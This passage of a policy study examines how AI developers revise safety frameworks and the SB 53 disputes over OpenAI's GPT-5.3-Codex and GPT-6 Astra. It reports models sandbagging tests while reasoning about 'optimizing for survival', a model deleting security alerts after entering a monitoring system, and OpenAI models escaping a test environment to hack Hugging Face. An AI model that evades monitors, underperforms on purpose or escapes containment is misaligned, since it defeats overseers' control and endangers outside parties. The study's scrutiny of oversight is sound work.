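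Companies were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict standard, they were silent about 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings. The same pattern appeared in seven of the eight pairs, although some of those pairs contained only two or four strengthenings. On the lenient standard, the figures were 33 and 30 percent, so companies gave some hint of both kinds of change about equally often but were vaguer about weakenings. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. In September 2025 it removed the number and the dates, and described its thresholds as "sharpened".

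Zhu does not conclude that companies hide bad news on purpose. The people who write changelogs may be more eager to describe the new measures they have worked on.

### How reliable the numbers are

Zhu, the study's only author, designed the rules, made the final decisions and had a hypothesis about the result. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first round of coding, and other Claude models did the checks. No other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic is one of the companies under study, which is another reason to want a human check. Zhu has published the materials for one.

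The models' codes matched closely on which changes were material and whether they strengthened or weakened a commitment, but less closely on whether a company had announced a change. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments, their agreement with Zhu on this point fell below the level that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced, which affects the strict rate, but only modestly. The two models' codes gave strict rates of 52 and 55 percent for the sample, compared with Zhu's 58.

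The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. The finding that readers can't fully identify most changes from a company's account is therefore more reliable than any exact figure for how many go completely unmentioned.

### Revisions since SB 53 took effect

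In six of the twelve pairs, the later version was published before 1 January 2026, so SB 53 did not require the company to justify the revision. The table shows the other six.

| Developer and date of new version | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened or removed, as a share of changes to existing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
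| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| xAI, June 2026 | 44 | No account | No account | 71% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

The combined strict rate was 67 percent for the five companies that gave an account, compared with 60 percent for the three earlier revisions that came with an account. These samples are too small to show the law's effect. The comparison also leaves out four revisions that Anthropic made between April and July 2026 and published with redlines. Those revisions would count as fully disclosed.

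SB 53 requires companies to give a reason for a modification, not to list its parts, so a high rate is not evidence of a violation. Several of these documents may not be SB 53 frameworks. Anthropic's is not, and Naver, a South Korean technology company, may not meet the law's thresholds. Only the individual cases can show whether a company has neglected the 30-day duty.

### xAI's unexplained revisions

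xAI has revised its policy four times without publishing a changelog, a blog post or any other explanation that Zhu could find. Three of those revisions came before SB 53 took effect. The fourth, dated 30 June 2026, is the one that could raise a legal question.

In June 2026, xAI removed one of the few numbers in its policy that outsiders could check, replacing it with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk it identifies. Since August 2025, the company had required a model to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty, before release. Gallagher reports that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week after publishing this rule, even though the model's MASK score was 71.9 percent. xAI justified the release by saying that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. If xAI released a model with the same score today, outsiders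 could no longer point to a numerical limit that the model had exceeded.

If this document is xAI's SB 53 framework, the company could lawfully drop the number, but it would have had to publish a justification by the end of July, assuming it made the change on the document's date. Zhu was still assembling the study in September and had found no justification. That is good reason to investigate, but Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law. Proving a violation would require establishing that xAI relies on this document for SB 53 and that it did not give its reasons elsewhere on its website.

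### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The best-known revision of 2026, to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, was also one of the most openly explained. The earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. If a model in training became too capable for the security measures in place, Anthropic would pause until it had improved them.

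Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay development in narrower circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. Version 3.0 also separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It introduces Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are not hard commitments.

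Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And some of the safeguards it might need for future models could be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND called protecting a model against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". In Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company had hoped its early promises would lead to a treaty or legislation, but "that hasn't materialized as of yet".

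Gallagher offers a less favorable explanation, that competition weakens any promise a company makes alone. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because acknowledging those capabilities could force a costly slowdown. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

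The 30-day duty did not apply to the rewrite, because the RSP is not Anthropic's SB 53 framework. If it had applied, Anthropic would probably have met it by publishing the new text and its reasons on the same day.

Anthropic's account of the changes ran to about 14,000 words, but Zhu still classifies 27 of the 86 material changes as silent. The end of the pause commitment counts as announced. However, Anthropic did not mention, for example, that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also removed detailed plans for security audits from the policy. The nearest equivalent Zhu found was a more general passage in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic's account did not connect to the change.

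### A changelog without the earlier texts

Anthropic has revised its Frontier Compliance Framework three times since December 2025. These revisions matter more under SB 53 than the rewrite of the RSP, but they are harder to study. Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the first three versions from the website hosting it, leaving only the fourth, from 24 July 2026. That version includes a changelog covering all three revisions.

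On 2 March 2026, a week after the RSP rewrite, Anthropic revised the framework's danger levels for all four main risk categories. According to the changelog, the purpose was "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Without the earlier text, a reader can't tell whether Anthropic raised or lowered those levels. When Anthropic published its plans for complying with SB 53, it praised the law for ensuring that transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" (Wu, *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, 2025).

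Withdrawing the old versions does not appear to violate SB 53, and the changelog gives a reason for each substantive revision, which may count as a justification. Anthropic's framework goes further than the law in one respect, by committing the company to publish a changelog, with justifications, within 30 days of any material update. Since Anthropic must follow its framework, failing to publish one on time could now be a violation.

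Readers can infer some of the missing information from Anthropic's RSP. On 26 May 2026 Anthropic revised that policy's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and 13 days later it revised the corresponding threshold in the compliance framework, giving the same reason in almost the same words. The redline of the RSP shows how the voluntary threshold changed, which suggests how the compliance framework's threshold changed. But the two documents may differ, so the redline can't replace the missing text.

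### A duty to list every change

Gallagher argues that even independent audits would not be enough, because auditors would be checking companies against weak rules the companies had written themselves. She agrees that lawmakers probably shouldn't write the technical rules, a view she shares with the AI policy writer Dean Ball, who defends SB 53's lack of prescribed standards. But she would prefer an independent body to write them, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for US company accounts.

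Zhu proposes a smaller change that leaves the content of the frameworks to the companies. A developer that revised its framework would have to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment, in a form that readers could check against the text. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's RSP would have required a list of five items.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already comes closer to this than SB 53 does. Companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office each update to their framework within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Zhu objects that a company could satisfy even this rule with a vague line about a whole group of commitments, as companies did for the partly announced changes in the study.

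Zhu would accept a redline as meeting the new duty, but recognizes that a company could technically comply by marking hundreds of edits and leaving readers to find the few that matter. Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as a material change to a single commitment. Readers could check a list of changes only if the developer kept old versions of its framework public.

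## The February 2026 allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in effect for less than six weeks when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The two sides disagree about the meaning of one table entry in OpenAI's safety policy, which the company had not changed. That meaning determines whether OpenAI needed safeguards against the model itself acting against the company's wishes.

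### A "High" rating for cybersecurity

OpenAI released the model on 5 February 2026. The company reported in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

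OpenAI had no definitive proof that GPT-5.3-Codex had a High capability for hacking, but the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. In one of them, Cyber Range, a model attacks a simulated computer network. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. A pass required only one success in 16 attempts, and the networks were easier targets than well-defended real ones. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a High capability, so it assumed one as a precaution.

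OpenAI also restricted access to the model. According to *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026), paying ChatGPT users could use it for everyday programming, but OpenAI delayed the full access that would let developers automate it at scale. Vetted security professionals could apply for more access.

These restrictions protect against malicious users, but the dispute is about safeguards against a misaligned model. Such a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and might deceive staff or disable the systems that monitor it to achieve them.

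### The disputed clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, dated 15 April 2025, sets out the risks and safeguards for each capability level in a table. The row for High cybersecurity capability contains the following:

| Column | Content |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations |
| Associated risk | Attackers could automate and scale up existing kinds of attack |
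| Associated risk, second paragraph | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of all other risks |
| Safeguards | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment"; contributions to cyberdefense |

Long-range autonomy appears in the row's description of the risk but not in its list of safeguards. Critics therefore read the row as requiring misalignment safeguards whenever OpenAI widely uses a model rated High for cyber capability inside the company. OpenAI reads it as requiring them only if the model can also act autonomously for long periods.

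In a note in the system card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that autonomy did not matter. It said it had meant that safeguards were needed when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions.

### The accusation and OpenAI's reply

The Midas Project's argument, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, and in Gallagher's account for the organization, has four steps:

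1. SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its published safety framework.
2. The framework required misalignment safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity, as OpenAI had rated this one.
3. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before deployment.
4. If the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model, so a note published with the release came too late.

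The group also argued that even if the safeguards depended on autonomy, OpenAI could not definitively prove that the model lacked it, and that an earlier, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies.

The Midas Project made this accusation publicly. Neither Nolan nor Gallagher mentions a formal complaint to the Attorney General, whose office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

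OpenAI rejected the accusation. A spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The company said the Midas Project had misinterpreted an ambiguous passage and that the system card clarified what it had meant. The spokesperson also said the model had completed its full testing and governance process and "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities". OpenAI based this conclusion on proxy tests, which measure related abilities, and on the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy.

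Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan or updated it before the release. He said he had read the documents and "it doesn’t look ambiguous to me". The AI safety writers Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion.

### Whether the Preparedness Framework was binding

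The allegation holds only if SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its Preparedness Framework at the time. OpenAI now designates its Frontier Governance Framework as the document it must follow under the law, but it published that framework on 28 May 2026, almost four months after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Even then, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Zhu's collection of safety policies contains no other OpenAI policy that was in force in February.

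OpenAI's reply supports the same conclusion. According to Nolan, the company disputed what the Preparedness Framework meant but did not claim that another document applied. That claim would also have been risky, because SB 53 had required a published framework since 1 January. OpenAI would have had to identify a different one or be accused of having none.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework predated SB 53 and did not fully match it. The framework defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the law's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. That mismatch might be a defect in the framework, but it would not release OpenAI from the commitments it made there. The Midas Project's premise that the framework was binding is therefore probably right, although OpenAI's reported statements do not settle the question.

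### What the clause requires

The wording of the safeguard favors the critics. It begins with "Require" and includes one condition, large-scale internal deployment, though OpenAI could have added autonomy as a second.

A separate table of what OpenAI calls "Research Categories" also supports them. For long-range autonomy, it lists requiring a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is High in any of the main risk categories. If that already covers autonomous models, the line in the cybersecurity row seems redundant unless it covers other models too. But OpenAI labels this a "potential response", so the cybersecurity row could be there to make the report a firm requirement in that category.

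OpenAI's reading fits the row as a whole better. The safeguards are "risk-specific", so each is meant to address a risk in the neighboring column. Only one risk in the row comes from the model itself, and its description begins with the words about autonomy. If a model lacks that autonomy, the row lists no risk for the misalignment safeguards to address.

The best evidence that the wording is ambiguous comes from a critic of OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary posted in April 2025, ten months before the dispute, stated that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards. A footnote added that these might apply only to models with long-range autonomy and that "it's not clear". OpenAI therefore did not invent the ambiguity to excuse the release. But the commentary leaned toward the stricter reading, and it was public long before OpenAI "recently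 realized" there was a problem.

The two readings are closer in practice than they look, because even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could have used GPT-5.3-Codex without additional safeguards if it had shown that the model lacked autonomy. In an appendix on misalignment, OpenAI lists five claims that could show its safeguards are good enough and says that one or more of them must address each plausible route to severe harm. One of these claims is that the model lacks the autonomous capability to carry out the harm.

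The critics and OpenAI disagree mainly about what OpenAI had to demonstrate. The critics say it had to make its case in a Safeguards Report, an internal document that the Safety Advisory Group uses to decide whether the protections are adequate. OpenAI says it needed such a report on misalignment only if it judged the model to be autonomous. Under both readings, much depends on how autonomous the model was.

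### The evidence on autonomy

OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to complete something like a serious cyberattack. That ability includes tricking people when necessary. A model could work unaided on a programming task for hours without meeting this definition.

Some results in OpenAI's system card suggest that GPT-5.3-Codex fell short. The model solved none of the challenges when the security company Irregular tested it on CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan and carry out attacks in several stages. In Irregular's tests, the model had often asked for hints, contrary to its instructions, when it gave up on a task.

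Other results point toward greater autonomy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, observed GPT-5.3-Codex making progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one of those scenarios, the model set off security alerts during its attack, found a key in a log, used it to enter the monitoring system, and deleted the alerts. This shows some of the skill at evading monitoring that makes an autonomous hacking model dangerous, but not that the model would act against OpenAI, because its task was to attack the network.

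The proxy tests do not settle the question. OpenAI gave Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model completes tasks using text commands, as an example of a proxy. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model scored 77.3 percent on version 2.0, compared with 64 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. But OpenAI admitted that it had no robust way to set a threshold for long-range autonomy, so an outsider can't tell whether a score of 77.3 percent is cause for concern.

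OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should likewise have assumed the model had long-range autonomy until it could rule that out. The model would then have needed the safeguards even under OpenAI's interpretation of the clause.

This argument is strong on consistency but weaker on what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI listed autonomy among its Research Categories, for which it committed to working toward rigorous tests but set no deadline. It also reserved the right to use "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. If OpenAI interprets the clause correctly, the Midas Project would probably have to show that the company judged wrongly or did not follow its own process. The public has not seen the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning.

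### Whether the safeguards were in place

OpenAI was unusually open about the limits of its internal safeguards. It monitored all internal use of Codex that went through its standard tools, but asynchronously, reviewing the model's actions after they had happened. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that this did not prevent harm in a way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

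OpenAI might have defended the monitoring anyway, because its framework mentions asynchronous review as one possible safeguard. It might also have relied on evidence that the model was well behaved. The company believed the monitoring showed a low tendency toward misalignment, and the testing organization Apollo Research found low rates of covert deception.

However, Apollo also found cases in which the model deliberately underperformed on tests, sometimes while reasoning about "optimizing for survival". The model scored 0.88 out of 1 on Apollo's sabotage tests, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo said such gains might reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to cause harm. OpenAI argued that the misalignment standard did not apply, and did not claim to have met it by any of these routes. The Midas Project therefore has good grounds for saying that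 OpenAI had not shown the safeguards, if they were required.

The accusation focuses on the model's release, but the disputed clause covers large-scale internal deployment, a term OpenAI does not define. Mowshowitz quotes a statement in which OpenAI's developers said they had used early versions of the model to debug its training and manage its deployment. If this use was extensive enough to count as large-scale, any violation may have begun before the model reached customers, though no earlier than 1 January, when SB 53 took effect.

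### Clarifying a rule or changing it

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. SB 53 also imposes a 30-day publication duty, which a company can't meet simply by announcing in a system card that a requirement no longer applies.

If the safeguards had always depended on autonomy, OpenAI changed nothing on 5 February and did not need to publish a new version. If the clause originally covered every High-cyber model in large-scale internal use, the note removed a requirement. OpenAI could argue that the system card was public and gave a reason, but SB 53 requires developers to publish the modified framework itself, and OpenAI left the new wording to a later version. If the note counts as a modification made on 5 February, OpenAI had until 7 March to publish the modified framework.

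Publishing a revised framework would not have excused an earlier violation, because OpenAI had to follow the old text until it changed it. OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute without changing the model or the safeguards, by adding a few words about autonomy to the framework before it began using the model widely.

### Good faith and liability

OpenAI's honesty about its interpretation matters for some of its duties but not others. The table shows how each reading would affect OpenAI's legal position, assuming the Preparedness Framework was its SB 53 framework.

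| Duty under SB 53 | If the safeguards apply regardless of autonomy | If the safeguards apply only with autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the framework | Probable violation, unless OpenAI had adequate evidence for one of the five claims | No violation if its judgment that the model lacked autonomy was sound |
| Avoid misleading statements about compliance | The claim of compliance was probably wrong, but the good-faith exception might protect it | The claim was accurate if the judgment about autonomy was sound; otherwise the exception might apply |
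| Publish material modifications | Possible violation if the note changed the rule | No violation, because the rule did not change |

OpenAI has a fair case that its claim of compliance was honest and reasonable, as the exception requires. It pointed out the ambiguity, explained its interpretation, and admitted the weakness of its tests, which a company trying to mislead the public would have little reason to do. The commentary from April 2025 also shows that an informed reader could find the clause unclear. A prosecutor could reply that Calvin, Adler and Mowshowitz found the clause clear, and that the company was more confident about autonomy than its evidence justified.

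None of this would help OpenAI with the duty to follow its framework. If a court adopted the critics' reading, OpenAI could owe a penalty even if it had acted honestly and reasonably. Nolan reports that penalties could run into millions of dollars, but the maximum is $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove more than one violation. Mowshowitz doubts that such sums would deter OpenAI, and writes that if fines were his only concern, he would not delay the release by even a day to avoid them.

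### Who interprets an unclear promise

As Gallagher points out, no independent body can settle a dispute like this before a model ships. OpenAI therefore interpreted its own rule and judged whether the model met it. Its framework gives the Safety Advisory Group the final say when it is unclear whether a model is covered, but has no similar procedure for unclear safeguards. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can reject its recommendations.

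SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework, but a court could interpret one if the Attorney General brought a case. In contract disputes, courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that drafted it. Applying that principle here would favor the Midas Project and give companies a reason to write clearly. If a court instead accepted any reasonable interpretation by the developer, a company could benefit from leaving a condition vague and choosing the more convenient meaning when a model was ready.

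Strict interpretation also has a drawback. Mowshowitz, who believes OpenAI violated the law, concedes that this would punish the company for making a good commitment and being honest about not having met it. A developer that had never mentioned misalignment safeguards for internal use would not have faced this accusation. Outsiders would also have known less about the gap if OpenAI had left the note and the admission about its monitoring out of the system card.

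### What happened to the clause

OpenAI does not appear to have made the promised clarification in the Preparedness Framework in the months that followed. The April 2025 version was still the latest in Zhu's collection in September 2026. OpenAI was still using the framework on 18 August, when it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a forthcoming model might reach the higher "Critical" level in cybersecurity.

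The same safeguard came under scrutiny again in July, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. The attack made the danger described in the clause much less hypothetical, though it doesn't show how autonomous GPT-5.3-Codex was five months earlier. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has publicly ruled on the February allegation.

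## The September 2026 allegation about GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

The Midas Project's second accusation is that OpenAI did not publish risk ratings for its models. In May 2026, the company defined three levels of capability, called risk tiers, in a new safety framework. It then made three major releases without publicly assigning any of the models to a tier. In February, there was at least room to argue about which document bound OpenAI, but this time the company has named it. It is still unclear whether that document, or SB 53 itself, requires OpenAI to assign the tiers and publish them.

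### Four risks and three tiers

Besides being the company's SB 53 framework, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the safety framework that it maintains under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI uses the European term "systemic risk" for the risks covered by either set of rules, and sorts them into four categories:

- **cyber offense**, or helping people carry out large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
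- **weapons**, meaning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones;
- **harmful manipulation**, such as influence operations and election interference;
- **loss of control**, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

OpenAI's definition of loss of control closely follows SB 53's wording on models that evade control or commit acts that would be serious crimes if a human committed them. The law's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation, so a missing manipulation rating would be a weak basis for a complaint in California.

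OpenAI describes three tiers for each category except manipulation.

| Category | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Gives help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known methods of attack | Gives small organizations substantial help by removing bottlenecks to larger operations | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
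| Weapons | Offers little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks, but not at an expert's level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations | Roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks; reliably evades detection in a variety of tests | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects; is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

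The categories are at different stages of development. OpenAI says it uses the cyber tiers to make decisions. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may address that risk better than testing beforehand. The loss-of-control tiers are also exploratory, except for risks related to AI self-improvement. But the table has no separate row for self-improvement, so a reader can't tell which parts of those tiers are settled.

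Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs tests with preset scores that indicate the model may have reached a new tier. It may add evidence from expert testers and outside evaluators, then makes what it calls a holistic judgment. If the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, OpenAI documents why; otherwise, it will not deploy the model without further measures.

### What the Midas Project alleges

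*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times, with the releases of a GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI assigned no tiers in their system cards. It instead rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says includes no assessment of loss of control.

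Johnston, the group's founder, said SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it". The accusation came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, which made the omission of a loss-of-control rating especially awkward.

The three releases could amount to fewer or more than three violations. The July version of GPT-5.6 may not have differed enough from the preview to need a second release report, and the preview would not have needed one if OpenAI had shared it mainly for evaluation. But a single release could violate both the duty to follow the framework and the duty to publish a complete report.

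OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through its system cards and safety frameworks. The company said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, while the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulations. Forlini does not report any explanation from OpenAI for leaving out the tiers.

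### What the system cards contain

Forlini's claim that the system cards have no section corresponding to any of the four categories goes too far, at least for Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains long sections on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, alignment (whether the model acts as its developer intends), and how well people can monitor the model. It also refers to cyber, biology and monitoring tests in the GPT-5.6 card. However, the Astra sections do not place the model in any of the new framework's tiers.

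OpenAI's ratings under the Preparedness Framework indicate the probable tier for two categories. The last column below is an inference from the wording of the two documents, not a rating by OpenAI.

| Category in the new framework | Astra's rating under the Preparedness Framework | Closest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Critical | Tier 3 |
| Weapons | High for biological and chemical risks | Tier 2 |
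| Loss of control | No overall rating; below High in AI self-improvement | Unclear |
| Harmful manipulation | No rating | OpenAI has not defined any |

The match is closest for cyber offense, where OpenAI describes Tier 3 and the Critical level in almost the same words. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system. The security company Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI still concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. The label "Tier 3" would add little information to that conclusion.

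OpenAI's High and Critical levels for weapons also translate easily, to Tiers 2 and 3. OpenAI treated Astra as High because it exceeded the company's indicative thresholds on three of four tests of whether a model could help novices create known threats. It stayed below the thresholds on all four current tests for the more dangerous Critical level, which concerns help for experts and fully automated work.

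No such translation is possible for loss of control, because the self-improvement rating covers only one way people might lose control of a model. OpenAI published plenty of related evidence, including a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But it did not turn this evidence into an overall rating in the alignment and monitoring sections. The Midas Project's complaint is therefore much more substantial for loss of control than for the other categories.

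### Did OpenAI promise to assign tiers?

Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to give each new model a tier in all four categories, with specified mitigations for each tier. OpenAI's wording is looser. The company promises to tailor safeguards to a model's capabilities "as appropriate", but doesn't list the safeguards for each tier. OpenAI can't assign a tier for manipulation because it has not defined any for that category.

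The most important qualification is OpenAI's statement that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". This most naturally means that OpenAI may do without a tier if the scale does not suit a particular risk or if it has no workable way to measure that risk. It would still need a reason, because the phrase would mean nothing if the company could skip the tiers whenever it liked.

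Other passages contain no such qualification. When OpenAI decides whether to accept a model's remaining risk, it says, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". It also says that models undergo tests before deployment to indicate whether they have reached a new tier. A company could hardly do this without forming some view of which tier a model belongs in, even if it never wrote the tier down.

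These passages support the Midas Project most clearly on cyber offense and weapons, where OpenAI presents the tiers as working tools. But in those categories, the Preparedness Framework ratings largely fill the gap. For loss of control, OpenAI could argue that assigning an exploratory tier was not yet practicable, though it did not make that argument in the reply Forlini quotes.

Such a defense would not cover everything OpenAI said about loss of control. In the same part of the framework, OpenAI says, without the qualifier "where appropriate and practicable", that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber offense, weapons and loss of control. The alignment and monitoring sections of the Astra card contain many test results, but no estimate of how likely or how severe a catastrophic loss of control would be.

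That omission may be a better basis for a complaint than the missing tier. OpenAI may have made the estimate internally. If so, it followed this part of its framework, and the dispute is about what it had to publish.

### Did OpenAI promise to publish them?

The section on model reporting contains no explicit promise to publish tiers. OpenAI says it documents the results of its risk assessments in a "Safety and Security Model Report", which it treats as the release report under SB 53. It also says it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when a model launches.

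"Details" could mean only those OpenAI selects, but "results" is harder to read so narrowly, because a tier is the result of comparing a model with the scale. If OpenAI did assign Astra a tier, it appears to have promised to record the tier in the same report that SB 53 requires it to publish. The case for publication therefore depends on both OpenAI's promise and the law.

OpenAI's wording also suggests that the model report and the system card could be separate documents. If OpenAI had published the tiers in a separate report, their absence from the system cards would prove little. But Forlini mentions no such report, and OpenAI cited only its system cards and frameworks in its reply.

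Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI explicitly committed to publishing a changelog, with justifications, within 30 days of any material update. It made no equally clear promise about tiers, which counts somewhat against the Midas Project's reading.

### Does SB 53 require publication anyway?

OpenAI may have had to publish the tiers even if it never promised to, because its release report must summarize both the assessments it made under its framework and their results. How this applies to Astra depends on what OpenAI did before releasing it, which outsiders don't know.

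| What OpenAI may have done | The Midas Project's best argument | OpenAI's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned a loss-of-control tier but did not publish it | The report omitted the main result of an assessment under the framework | A summary need not contain every result, and the card gives the underlying evidence |
| Reviewed the tiers without choosing one | OpenAI did not complete the assessment it described | It promised to review the tiers, not to choose one |
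| Did not use the loss-of-control tiers | OpenAI did not follow its framework | Using them was not yet appropriate or practicable |

OpenAI's position is weakest if it assigned a tier and omitted it from the summary. Readers would normally expect a summary to include the conclusion, even if it leaves out many details. However, SB 53 does not specify how complete the summary must be, and OpenAI could fairly point out that its monitoring results are more informative than a number from one to three. A court might accept that OpenAI had summarized the assessment in substance.

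Confidentiality would be a weaker defense, because a developer that redacts its report must generally describe what it removed. In the Astra card, OpenAI says it withheld parts of an internal report on its safeguards, including information that attackers could use. That explanation does not cover withholding the tier a model has reached.

OpenAI's internal documents would probably show which row of the table is correct. The company says it records why it judges a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that judgment might no longer hold. For Astra, that record should show whether OpenAI considered the loss-of-control tiers and what it concluded. The framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing that record.

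### Two frameworks for the same model

OpenAI's reply suggests that the company sees the Preparedness Framework as its real safety policy and the Frontier Governance Framework as a description of how that policy meets the law. When OpenAI published the newer framework, it said the document applied "relevant parts" of the older approach to specific regulatory obligations. On this view, a Preparedness assessment of Astra already covers most of what the newer framework describes.

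But an SB 53 framework is also binding. When OpenAI writes in its framework that "we review the risk tiers", it must then carry out that review. If the description was wrong, OpenAI may have failed to follow its framework or made a misleading statement about its safety practices, although the good-faith exception could protect the statement.

The two documents only partly overlap. The Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control as a whole, and it applies whether or not a model reaches SB 53's computing threshold. OpenAI acknowledges that the documents may define catastrophic risk differently. The newer document sets its thresholds for such risks close to the law's and far below the Preparedness Framework's.

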